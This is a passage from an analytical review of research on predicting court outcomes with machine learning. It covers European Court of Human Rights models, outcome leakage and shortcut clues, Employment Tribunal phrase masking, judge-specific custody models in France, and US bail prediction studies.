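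The same network did much worse at predicting which articles the state had violated, with an F1 of 60.0. In one case of police violence, the words that a similar network weighted most heavily included "concussion" and "bruises", but also the name of the city. Chalkidis and colleagues warned that displaying such words was far from giving a justification that a lawyer could trust.

### Facts written after the outcome

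None of these models was supposed to receive the outcome, but the facts can contain traces of it. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft the facts section during the proceedings and finish it only after the Court has decided. A writer who knows the result may drop facts that turned out not to matter and dwell on those that did, which would be a subtle form of leakage.

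Aletras and colleagues knew of the danger and gave reasons to think it limited. The Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute its account. These are good reasons to think that the Court states the facts accurately, but an accurate account could still reveal the outcome through which facts it includes and emphasizes.

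Medvedeva and colleagues tested this with documents that the Court publishes earlier in a case. When the Court takes up certain applications, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with some questions, often years before the judgment. They trained models on these summaries and, separately, on the facts sections for the same cases. The table gives the macro-F1 of hierarchical BERT on cases decided each year, after training on earlier cases.

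| Year of decision | Facts section, finished afterwards | Summary, written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Except in 2020, for reasons the researchers could not find, the model did far better with the facts sections, which were finished after the ruling, than with the summaries. They suspect that the ruling shapes how the Court formulates the facts. They ruled out length as an explanation because shortening the facts sections made little difference to a support vector machine's performance. However, the summaries give only the applicant's side, while the facts sections also draw on the government's reply and the Court's investigation. Some of the gap must come from this legitimate extra information.

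Formatting may account for some of the rest. The researchers counted applications rejected as inadmissible on their merits as non-violations, and the Court lays out those decisions differently from full judgments. The early summaries all share one format, so their format gives no clue to the outcome. The support vector machine also relied on longer phrases with the facts sections (about 2.5 words on average, against 1.4 for the summaries), as one would expect if stock sentences were helping it.

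Most published studies do not attempt the harder task of predicting a judgment from information available before it. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers on courts around the world and found only 12 that did. Those 12 reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. One of the other 159 reported 98% for the European Court of Human Rights.

More recent work guards against obvious leaks of the outcome into the models' input. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tests models on predicting how much compensation the Court awarded, and withholds the applicant's claim, the Court's reasoning on compensation, the ruling and the tables of awards. But the models still receive the judgment's facts section, whose wording could reflect the result.

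### How inadmissible cases stood out

T.Y.S.S and colleagues, a team that included an expert on the Court, found much cruder clues in the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues had built. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations, 2,608 were inadmissible, which is legally different from finding no violation. If an applicant misses the deadline, for example, the Court doesn't examine whether the state violated anyone's rights.

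They also look different on the page. In a full judgment, a separate procedure section comes first and says who the applicant is and who represents them. The dataset left this section out. In an inadmissible case the same information sits at the start of the facts, nearly always in one stock sentence with the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the non-violations and only 17% of the violations. (One sentence in the paper has the correlation the other way round, but its counts and a later experiment agree with each other.)

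The paragraph numbers were a second clue. The Court numbers paragraphs through the whole document, and a full judgment has a procedure section before the facts, so its facts start at a higher number. The first number in the text averaged 6.1 for violations and 1.8 for non-violations.

Simple arithmetic shows how far such clues could take a model. Suppose it answered "no violation" whenever it found "represented" and "violation" otherwise. It would be right on 68% of the non-violations and 83% of the violations, or about three quarters of the training cases. A model that could recognise every inadmissible case, and answered "violation" to everything else, would do better still:

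(2,608 + 3,551) / 7,100 ≈ 87%

Such a model would encode nothing about human rights. The test cases have a different mix of outcomes, so the 87% doesn't apply directly to them, but it makes a macro-F1 of 82 look much less impressive.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues then checked whether a trained network relied on these clues. Their baseline, a model similar to hierarchical BERT, had a macro-F1 of 81.23 on the ordinary test. When they deleted only the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.16. A coin toss had scored 49.1 on the same test set in the 2019 study.

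Part of this collapse may reflect unfamiliar input. The network may also have treated missing paragraph numbers as a sign of inadmissibility, because some inadmissible cases in the training data were too short to have them. Either way, its answers depended on paragraph numbering, which no judge would consider.

Retraining without the numbers brought the score back to 82.67, but the stock sentence was still there. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case where the Court had found a violation, the predicted label flipped. They don't say how often this happened.

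### Decision trees, an expert and an adversary

Paragraph numbers are easy to delete once someone has noticed them. T.Y.S.S and colleagues worked in stages to find clues that had gone unnoticed and to stop the network from using them.

They began with decision trees, simple models that apply a few yes-or-no tests, here whether a word occurs in the text. Each tree was three tests deep, so it used only the most predictive words. The researchers noted those words, removed them from the data, trained new trees, and repeated this several times. They filtered out very rare words and gave the remaining list to their expert.

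The expert marked each word that could not by itself play a part in legal reasoning. For predicting any violation, the marked words included "represented", "national", "mr", "lawyer" and "summarised". This took the expert much less time than annotating whole cases would have. Some choices are debatable. Besides "also" and "could", the list for predicting violations of particular articles includes "detained", although Article 5 protects people against unlawful detention.

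The last stage was adversarial training. One part of the network turns the text into an internal summary made of numbers, and another part predicts the outcome from that summary. The researchers added further parts, called discriminators, that try to recover the unwanted information from the same summary: which marked words the text contained, which state was the defendant and how long the text was. Each discriminator learns to reduce its own error. The rest of the network learns to minimise

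error on the outcome − λ₁ × error on words − λ₂ × error on state − λ₃ × error on length

where each λ sets how much that clue matters. Because of the minus signs, the network does better when the discriminators do worse. It is therefore under pressure to keep whatever helps to predict the outcome and to discard whatever would reveal the clues.

The researchers then compared the paragraphs the network relied on most with those that experts had marked as relevant. They used a technique called integrated gradients to score how much each paragraph contributed to the prediction. If the experts had marked five paragraphs in a case, the researchers took the network's top five and counted how many matched. The table shows the average overlap in percent, over 25 test cases for predicting any violation and 50 for predicting violations of particular articles.

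| | Any violation | Violation of particular articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28.22 | 36.65 |
| Baseline network | 29.73 | 40.10 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.53 | 41.93 |
| All corrections | 34.48 | 45.95 |

On article violations, the baseline scored about 3.5 points above random choice and the corrected network scored about 9 points above it, with a standard error of about 3 for each score. This is a real improvement, but more than half of the corrected network's top paragraphs were still ones the experts had not marked. The dataset for this task contained only admissible cases, so the gain didn't come from fixing the problem with inadmissible ones.

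The two networks predicted article violations almost equally well, with a macro-F1 of 58.80 before the corrections and 58.06 after, so these scores alone would not show the difference in focus.

Expert-marked passages are a rough measure, though. For article violations, the annotators marked paragraphs that supported the applicant's allegations, which may not be the ones that decided the case. Nobody had measured how much experts would agree with each other, so it is unclear what a good score would be. A network could also focus on the right paragraphs but combine them wrongly, as the welfare networks did with age and distance.

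The subject of a complaint is also a clue to the outcome, and it is hard to remove. When applicants in the training data alleged a breach of Article 6, the Court found one 85% of the time, so a network can score well by predicting a violation whenever a case is about a trial. T.Y.S.S and colleagues therefore gave the baseline the articles the applicant had invoked as input, and also scored it using only rejected allegations as the negative cases. Its macro-F1 was 58.95 on this stricter measure, compared with 68.23 on the usual one.

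### Whether models use precedent as judges do

Judges at the Court support their conclusions by citing earlier judgments. A trained model's closest equivalent to these precedents is its training cases. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) asked whether models rely on the same earlier cases as judges do.

The researchers used influence functions to estimate how the model's error on a new case would change if one training case counted slightly more. Measuring each training case's effect directly would mean removing it and retraining the model, which would take too long with about 8,000 cases. The researchers compared the estimates with two sets of precedents: the cases the judges had cited, and all earlier cases in which applicants had invoked the same articles.

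The highest correlation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.18, for earlier cases that invoked the same articles and had also ended in a violation. Judges also distinguish precedents, explaining why an earlier case with a different outcome doesn't settle the new one. Correlations for these precedents ranged from −0.026 to 0.020. Better prediction didn't bring closer agreement. The model with the lowest F1 (0.64) had an overall correlation of 0.137, and the one with the highest (0.68) had 0.085.

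The correlations for cited cases are even lower, at most 0.013, but they are hard to interpret. If a judge cites ten cases out of 8,000, even a model that ranked those ten at the top would have a correlation of only about 0.06. The broader set avoids this problem but includes thousands of cases that no judge would think of citing, so 0.18 may mostly show that the models respond to similar subjects. The result for distinguished precedents is more informative, because a judge has to see which difference matters to distinguish a case, and there is little sign that the models do anything comparable.

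### When the judges disagree

*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) questions the practice, common to all these studies, of treating the Court's decision as the right answer. A Chamber of seven judges hears most of the cases it examines, and a few go on to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which may reach a different result. Nobody knows what the Grand Chamber would have decided in the others.

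The researchers trained models on Article 6 cases from before 2015, handling the Chamber decisions in nine ways. These included accepting the decisions as they stood, leaving them out, keeping only the unanimous ones, and counting a case as a violation if even one judge had voted for it. For one ordinary case that a Chamber had decided, the average prediction ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the method, where 1 means a certain violation. They examined the case and found no clear reason for the difference.

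None of the models predicted well. The usual approach, which accepts Chamber decisions as they stand, had a Matthews correlation of 14.43 out of 100 on later Chamber cases and slightly below zero on Grand Chamber cases. There were only 34 Grand Chamber cases, too few to show which method is best. Still, the study shows that every score in this field is ambiguous, because a prediction that contradicts a four-to-three decision may reflect either a failure to learn the law or agreement with the three judges in the minority.

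### A language model that can recite the test

The training data of large language models already includes a good deal of law. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and relevant national law from recent Article 10 cases. To judge a restriction on speech, the Court asks whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

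The model nearly always went through these steps, even when the prompt didn't mention them. But it predicted only 17 or 18 of 22 cases correctly, depending on the prompt, and always answering "violation" would have got 17 right. Three law students compared its reasoning with the Court's and rated how thoroughly it had handled each step. The ratings were about the same whether the prediction was right (4.27 out of 5) or wrong (4.20).

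This is weak evidence that reasoning and accuracy are unrelated in general, because there were only five non-violations and the ratings were bunched near the top of the scale. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. The individual mistakes are more informative. In one case, prison authorities in Türkiye withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted this because people could hide messages in large bundles of loose copies, and staff could not reasonably check them all. The model could state the rule, but its analysis gave too little weight to the purpose of the restriction and the practical difficulty of running a prison without it.

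### Prediction without legal reasoning

Some critics think better data would not fix the basic problem. In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism* (2018), Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell criticise the 2016 study for treating judging as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. Lawyers try to persuade a court by arguing about what the facts and precedents mean. If only prediction matters, persuasion has no place, and Pasquale and Cashwell fear that wide use of such models would damage the rule of law.

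Medvedeva and McBride quote a related objection from Bench-Capon, that "in Law the explanation is what matters", along with a warning that a model can learn only from past decisions, so the law might stagnate if judges followed it. The evidence on precedents and marked passages supports the claim that these models don't reason as judges do, but it doesn't show that no model could.

The natural reply, following Holmes, is that a forecast can help a client even if it contains no legal reasoning. Medvedeva and McBride, though critical of the field, give a realistic example. Once the Court has sent its summary of the case to the government, an applicant could use a model to estimate the chance of winning and decide whether to settle.

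Some of the clues that T.Y.S.S and colleagues removed are useful for this purpose. Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately left names and places in their data because some states are notorious for violating particular rights. An applicant's lawyer should consider a state's reputation, even though a judge must not rule against the state because of it.

The forecasts would have to be good enough to help, and so far their advantage is small and inconsistent. On cases decided in 2019, hierarchical BERT working from the early summaries was right 65% of the time, compared with 58% for always predicting a violation. In 2020 the model's accuracy was 62%, below the 67% that always predicting a violation would have given.

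Medvedeva and colleagues also run a public website, JURI SAYS, that forecasts the outcomes of pending cases. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, cautions that the site's forecasts use only part of the information the judges will consider, and that relying on them may encourage lawyers to base their plans on something other than the legal merits.

The importance of giving reasons depends on who receives the forecast. Medvedeva and McBride consider explanations grounded in law desirable but not essential for lawyers, who can supply their own. They consider such explanations essential for people without a lawyer, who could not otherwise make sense of the result, and for any system that replaces a judge, because the losing side would need grounds to challenge the decision.

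## Removing outcome clues from UK Employment Tribunal judgments

The UK Employment Tribunal decides disputes between workers and employers over matters such as dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. Its judgments, like those of the European Court of Human Rights, may hint at the outcome in their account of the facts. Using the parties' earlier filings would avoid this problem, but researchers can rarely get them. *How can we… use AI to predict the outcome of court cases?* (University of Cambridge, 2024) reports that a team that had trained models on these judgments identified such hints as an issue it had yet to explore. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) removed suspected clues from the text and measured how much worse the predictions became.

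### Short summaries of 33,158 claims

One judgment often covers several claims, so a worker may win on unpaid wages but lose on discrimination. Watson and colleagues therefore predicted each claim separately. Their data contain 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The other 11.7% had no final result yet, for example because the tribunal had asked for more evidence.

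The label "lost" includes claims that the claimant withdrew or settled, and claims that the tribunal dismissed for lateness. An earlier paper on the same tribunal, *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024), warns that an unsuccessful claim may have had good prospects at the start, since claimants can lose just by failing to turn up with their evidence. Even a model that predicted every label correctly would not necessarily identify the claims that were good in law.

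For each claim, the models received only a description of about six words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts of about 80 words. GPT-4 had written the summaries from the judgments for an earlier dataset, described in *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024). The prompt was meant to keep outcomes out of the summaries, but GPT-4 had access to the whole judgment when it selected the facts.

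A language model labelled the outcomes of 32,030 claims for training. A legal expert read the full judgments and labelled the outcomes of the 1,128 test claims, which came from different judgments than the training claims. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law then predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same short texts the models received.

The students also marked any text that gave the outcome away, and at least one student marked such text in 289 test claims, about a quarter of the total. Nearly all the conventional models scored higher on these claims than on the rest, which suggests that they used the giveaways, although these claims may also have been easier for other reasons. The unmarked claims may still contain clues, because the written instructions asked the students only about outcomes that the text revealed explicitly.

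### Sufficiency, reliance and recoverability

For the main experiments, Watson and colleagues used a simple model whose workings they could inspect. It looks for the 5,000 most common three-word phrases, gives each a weight for or against each outcome, and adds up the weights. Its macro-F1 was 62.27 out of 100, about as good as any model in the study.

The language model DeepSeek then reviewed the 5,000 phrases without their weights and flagged 200 that might reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The flagged phrases were more likely than the others to have very large weights. The researchers used this list in three experiments.

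| Experiment | Phrases in training | Phrases in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Sufficiency | Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| Reliance | All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| Recoverability | All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

The sufficiency test measures whether the suspected clues are enough to predict outcomes without any other information, and they nearly are. A model that always answered "lost" would score about 22, if the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. The 200 phrases alone give about 85% of the original model's improvement over that score.

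The reliance test hides the 200 phrases from the original model when it makes predictions, without retraining it. Any fall in the score reflects how much the trained model had relied on those phrases. The score fell by 1.42 points.

In the recoverability test, the model never has access to the phrases, so it must learn other ways to predict the outcomes. It scored only 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit shortcuts when available but can still extract "genuine legal signals" without them.

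The first two results are compatible if the other 4,800 phrases contain much of the same information as the 200 flagged ones. The 200 phrases alone could then give most of the predictive performance, and removing them would barely lower it. The shared information could be the facts of the dispute, which the flagged phrases happen to accompany, or the outcome expressed in other words. For example, if "claimant failed to" is on the list but "the claimant failed" is not, a model could still use the second phrase after the first is removed. The recoverability test gives a high score whether the remaining phrases reveal the facts or the outcome.

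The differences are also small for a test of this size. Watson and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but with 1,128 claims, an accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. The changes in score may be less uncertain, because every version of the model was tested on the same claims, but it is hard to be sure that a fall of 1.42 points or a recovery of 0.77 is real. Removing 200 unflagged phrases with similar weights would also have been a useful comparison, because losing any 200 informative phrases might lower the score.

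### Disagreement over the 200 phrases

All three tests depend on the list being roughly right. To check it, a law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged 30 phrases without knowing how DeepSeek had classified them. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the phrases as explicit or implicit clues and had not flagged the other 10. The PhD candidate agreed with DeepSeek on 67% of the phrases and the professor on 53%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other on 73%. Someone who called every phrase a clue would also have agreed with DeepSeek on 67%.

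Watson and colleagues argue that the list only needs to be rich in clues, not precise. That is reasonable for the sufficiency test if most of the flagged phrases are clues. But the professor disagreed with DeepSeek on 14 phrases, and DeepSeek had left at most 10 of those unflagged, so the professor must have rejected at least four of the 20 flagged phrases, and possibly as many as 14.

Missed clues matter more for the recoverability test. If one of the 10 phrases that DeepSeek passed was a clue, the same rate among all 4,800 unflagged phrases would mean about 480 missed clues, more than twice as many as DeepSeek found. An estimate from 10 phrases is very rough, but the sample is too small to rule out a number like this.

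One of the paper's examples shows how hard the classification is. It lists "unauthorised deduction from" as a clue that pointed to a win, but the phrase is also part of the usual name for an unpaid wages claim, which a worker would use on the claim form long before any judgment.

The phrase would predict wins even if it revealed nothing about the judge's decision, because success rates differ greatly between types of claim. In the Ministry of Justice's *Employment Tribunals and EAT Statistics, 2011-12* (2012), counting default judgments, claimants won about 72% of the wages complaints that ended at a hearing, but only about 14% of the race discrimination complaints. Success rates still differed in 2020–21, when 3% of race discrimination claims succeeded at a hearing and 12% failed, compared with 8% and 5% for claims of all types, according to official figures reported in Joseph England's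 *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’* (2023).

The score of 56.07 may therefore overstate how much the models could gain from leaked outcomes, since some of it probably comes from the type of claim. But this also weakens the conclusion about legal signal. The description of the claim stays in the input after masking, so a model can predict many outcomes correctly by learning that wages claims tend to win and discrimination claims tend to lose. The fact that most similar claims fail is not a reason to reject a particular claim.

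### Why the models beat the law students

The students' macro-F1 was about 51, lower than even the score of the model that used only the 200 phrases. Watson and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the models are better at legal reasoning.

The students had no set of labelled claims to learn from, whereas the models had 32,030. These would have taught a model how often each type of claim wins and what an unfinished case looks like in an 80-word summary. DeepSeek, when it had to predict outcomes without any examples, scored 47, and with five examples it scored 54. The students' result lies between the two. (The paper says that all the models beat the students, but its own figure of 47 contradicts this.)

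The small "other" class also makes up a third of the macro-F1. In the earlier study by Xie and colleagues, which predicted the result of whole cases, two law PhD students had F1 scores of 0.708 for wins and 0.802 for losses but 0 for "other". That class often depends on procedural details that a short summary may leave out. If the students in the new study had done equally well on wins and losses, and again got no "other" claims right, their macro-F1 would have been:

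(0.708 + 0.802 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.50

This is close to their actual score, so the students may have been quite good at telling winning claims from losing ones. In the earlier study they beat the best model, with an F-score of 0.672 against 0.564 when each class was weighted by its size.

### What the remaining signal could be

Watson and colleagues also make the more modest claim that "useful predictive signal" remains after masking. Their results support this, because the score clearly doesn't depend on those 200 phrases. In a talk, *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, Steffek (2026), a co-author of the study, goes further and says that shortcut learning "can be remedied". That claim is too strong, since masking phrases can't restore a fact that GPT-4 or the judge left out because it didn't fit the result.

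The judge's name can also help a model predict outcomes in these cases, although it is neither a leaked outcome nor a legal reason to decide for either side. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, predicted outcomes at the same tribunal and gave some of their models the judge's name. This raised one language model's macro-F1 from 57.22 to 60.07, about twice the change that masking produced in the reliance test. The comparison is loose because the two studies use different outcome classes and Sójka and colleagues ran each model only once. A model that never receives the name might still pick up some of the same information from the judge's writing habits.

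The score of 61.62 could therefore come from legally relevant facts, the type of claim, leftover clues, traces of the judge, or some mixture of these. The three tests don't show how much each contributes.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Part of the answer might be easy to get, since the expert who labelled the test claims also sorted them into six types, including unfair dismissal, discrimination and money owed. Scoring the retrained model within each type would show how much it has learned beyond each type's success rate, because a model that used only the type would predict the same outcome for every claim of that type.

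If researchers could get claim forms and employers' response forms, they could use these instead of judgments and avoid the hints that come from writing after the decision. A model might still predict well from the forms by learning which types of claim usually succeed, so accurate predictions alone would not show that it had learned the underlying norms.

The most informative test would use a targeted set of case summaries and change one thing at a time. Xie and colleagues give the example of disability discrimination, where the claimant has to prove, among other things, that they have a disability. Lawyers could write two summaries that describe the same job and treatment and differ only in whether the claimant's condition counts as a disability. A third summary could keep the facts of the first but add or remove wording such as "the claimant failed to". A model that uses the legal requirement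 should change its answer only for the second summary. A model that depends on leftover clues would tend to change it only for the third, and one that relies only on success rates would not change it at all.

The phrase-counting model would probably fail, since it can detect a decisive fact only if the fact appears in one of its 5,000 common phrases. A larger language model would have a better chance. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built a test of this kind for Chinese criminal law, with some edits that should change the decision and others that should not. Language models often reacted to irrelevant changes and confused similar statutes. Another option is to keep the facts and change the law. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes a benchmark called LawShift, in which leading models given amended statutes still applied the old law.

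But paired cases can contain shortcuts too. For *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help make 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. In each pair, a single legal condition decides whether the facts establish the charge. Two models trained on such pairs scored about 99% on new pairs. On other collections, where half the cases lacked the evidence to support the charge, the models were right only 50–51% of the time and accepted the charge in 94–97% of the cases without enough evidence. They had probably learned how the edited cases were written.

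For the tribunal, it would be safer to use the pairs only for testing, and to have lawyers write them in more than one style. If a model trained on ordinary claims still gave the right answers on them, that would be much better evidence of legal signal than a score that holds steady when 200 phrases are removed.

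## Individual judges' habits in French custody and US bail decisions

One model of Employment Tribunal cases predicted better when it was given the judge's name, which suggests that judges at the same tribunal don't all decide alike. A court's records may therefore contain several standards. Suppose one family judge always follows a twelve-year-old's wish to live with a particular parent, and a colleague with just as many cases gives such wishes no weight. A model trained on both judges' files would probably learn to give the child's wishes partial weight, which neither judge does.

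In *The Judge Variable*, the French legal scholar Guillaume Zambrano looked for differences between judges by training a separate model for each of 13. Researchers studying bail in the United States have also examined whether the factors that sway judges are ones they are supposed to consider.

### One model per judge

Zambrano studied French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, because the law gives judges wide discretion in these decisions. Under the civil code, a child may live with one parent or alternate between both. The code lists factors a judge may consider, including the child's wishes, earlier arrangements and violence between the parents, but does not specify how much each should count. The dataset contains 18,937 rulings, one per child, from 10,306 cases. The courts placed 67% of the children with their mother and 22% with their father,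 and ordered shared residence for the rest.

Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, extracted 31 facts from each judgment, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, whether either parent had a history of abuse, and who lived near the school. The models that predicted these outcomes used these facts rather than the text of the judgments. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with random French words, because French law makes it a crime to use the names to compare judges or predict their decisions.

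Zambrano used 500 hand-labelled rulings to check the outcomes Llama extracted, but did not check the facts it extracted. Since those facts come from finished judgments, some may also reveal the outcome. For example, an entry for "parental fitness" could easily reflect the court's conclusion about the parent.

Each of the 13 judges had made more than 300 rulings. A general model learned from 11,975 rulings by the other judges. Zambrano held back a fifth of each set for testing and tried three standard methods, each with two ways of balancing the training data. The highest macro-F1 was 92.85%, for a Lyon judge whom the study calls Orillon, while the general model reached 82.63% at best. The general model had 20 to 100 times as much data according to the abstract, but about 15 to 39 times as much by the paper's counts.

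Zambrano also tested each model on the decisions of all the other judges. If judges applied the same law to the facts, Zambrano reasoned, it should not matter whose rulings a model had learned from. If legal realists are right that outcomes depend on the judge, a model should do well on its own judge's cases and worse on other judges' cases. The results mostly fit the second prediction. Each judge's model was compared with the general model on that judge's own cases, using three methods for each of 13 judges, and it did better in 31 of the 39 comparisons. It usually did worse on other judges' cases. Zambrano concludes that judges follow "idiosyncratic rules" and that the results support legal realism.

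### How much of the gap comes from the judge

The ten-point gap between the two best scores exaggerates the difference. Orillon's test set had only 63 rulings, and the model got three of them wrong. Macro-F1 gives a third of its weight to shared residence, which Orillon ordered in just seven of the 63. One more mistake on those seven would have lowered the score from 92.9% to 90.0%. The 92.9% was also the highest of 78 scores for single judges. The same method scored 86.54% on the same rulings when the training data was balanced the other way.

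The two best scores also come from different cases, and some judges' cases may be easier to predict. A fairer comparison tests both models on the same rulings. In the published comparison for the method that produced the 92.85% score, the general model scored 88.59% on Orillon's cases and Orillon's own model scored 86.54%. But averaged over all 13 judges, the judges' own models scored higher than the general model, by about 5, 3 and 6 points with the three methods.

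The advantage of 3 to 6 points may have little to do with judges' habits. The average case involves nearly two children, and siblings share parents, homes and requests. Zambrano does not say whether the split between training and test sets kept siblings together. If it did not, each judge's own model was partly tested on families that were also in its training data, while the general model's training data included none of them. This overlap alone could make a model do better on its own judge's cases than on other judges' cases, even if all judges decided alike.

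The judges also worked in different places and years. The share of children placed with their mother ranged from 58% for a judge in Réunion to 75% for one in Lyon, and differences between either the judges or the families could explain this. Llama's form left out the child's age, as well as the earlier arrangements and expert reports that the code mentions. If these factors differ from court to court, a model can learn a local pattern unrelated to the judge's preferences.

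A similar problem affects a result that *The Judge Variable* cites in support. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. But the judge elected for the defendant state normally sits on the case, so the surnames are also strong evidence of which state is the defendant.

Local custom doesn't seem to explain everything in the French data. Zambrano's 13 judges included two from Caen, two from Lyon, and one who had served in both cities. With the random forest method, a model tested on the cases of a colleague from the same court did better than the average model from another city in two of the four comparisons, and worse in the other two. But these comparisons are noisy. With the same method, the model of a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92.14% on the cases of the judge on Réunion,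 whose own model scored 84.68%. This is probably because the test set had only 72 rulings, since a judge's own habits should explain their rulings at least as well as another judge's habits do.

### Discretion and its limits

Much of what the models learned was probably law that all the judges follow. French civil judges may rule only on what the parties request, so they often have little to decide if only one parent asks for custody. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes from the general model's input, its F1 score with random forests fell from 0.79 to 0.61. No other group of facts mattered nearly as much.

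Removing facts about the parents' conduct, such as abuse, neglect and addiction, made almost no difference. Zambrano takes this to mean that such evidence matters less in practice than it should in law. That may be so, but only 6.9% of the rulings reported abuse by the father. Abuse could decide all of those cases and still have little effect on the average score, much like the age condition in Bench-Capon's invented benefit. Zambrano would need a test set focused on abuse to find out.

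Even if the differences between judges are real, they wouldn't show that judges disregard the law. A judge who cares most about keeping children near their school and one who cares most about what the children want may both be applying the code correctly, because it lists factors and leaves judges to weigh them. Zambrano's results are evidence against the old theory that judges merely state what the law dictates, so that each case has one right answer. They are much weaker evidence against the view that the law limits judges' choices without fixing them, as one would expect under such a code.

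The same defence is weaker where the law defines who qualifies. *The Judge Variable* describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) that compared three judges who often granted asylum with three who rarely or never did. Minors and LGBT claimants fared much better before the generous judges. That gap is hard to defend as a choice of weights, since the judges are supposed to apply the same definition of a refugee. But the study also found that these claimants were more likely to come before the strict judges, so the two groups did not hear the same mix of cases.

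### Comparing bail decisions with their purpose

American bail law gives judges a narrower task than French custody law does. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. Researchers can therefore check judges' decisions against what released defendants went on to do.

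By that standard, judges are inconsistent. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of both main bail studies discussed below, writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge varies from day to day. Another economist, Ashesh Rambachan, estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

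*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares New York judges' decisions with a model that predicted defendants' behaviour. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used differences between judges. Because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and had the model "jail" the riskiest of them until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They knew how everyone in this group had behaved, so they could compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's.

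In one simulation, releasing people by predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the same gains were possible with smaller racial disparities. Judges might reasonably care about violence or racial inequality as well as total crime, but these results suggest that such concerns don't easily explain their choices.

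Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Such a model can make better decisions than the judges it imitates because it averages out their day-to-day inconsistency, but it repeats mistakes that they make consistently, such as giving too much weight to the current charge. It learns what judges do from the same files that the other model uses to learn about risk. Cases where the two models' results conflict are good places to look for departures from the law's purpose.

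### What the photographs added

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for such departures by studying defendants' faces, which a court file would not normally mention. They used 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. One model predicted detention from the charge, criminal record, age and sex, and a second used only the pixels of the police photograph.

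Combining both models gave an AUROC of 0.780, while the photograph alone gave 0.625. Since guessing scores 0.5, the researchers calculate that the face accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

of the predictable part of judges' decisions. Another measure, the share of variation explained, puts it at 27%. These figures show how far the photograph can go by itself, like the test of the 200 flagged phrases in the tribunal study. They don't show how much worse the combined model would be without the photograph, because a face also reveals sex and approximate age, which the arrest records already contain.

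The photographs also contained predictive information that the researchers could not trace to known influences. They paid online workers to rate the faces for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. These ratings, together with age, sex and race, gave an AUROC of 0.586, below the photograph model's 0.625. They explained only 22% of the variation in that model's predictions, and sex accounted for most of that 22%.

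To find out what else the model had learned, the researchers generated artificial faces and gradually altered each one to raise or lower its predicted chance of detention. This produced pairs of faces that differed mainly in the features the model responded to. Online participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher prediction and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference, many said it was how well groomed the person looked. When the researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, participants described the remaining difference as a wider or heavier face.

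A separate group of workers rated real photographs for grooming and facial heaviness. Judges detained the least groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best groomed quarter, and the quarter with the thinnest faces 7 points more often than the quarter with the heaviest. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by 4.8 points.

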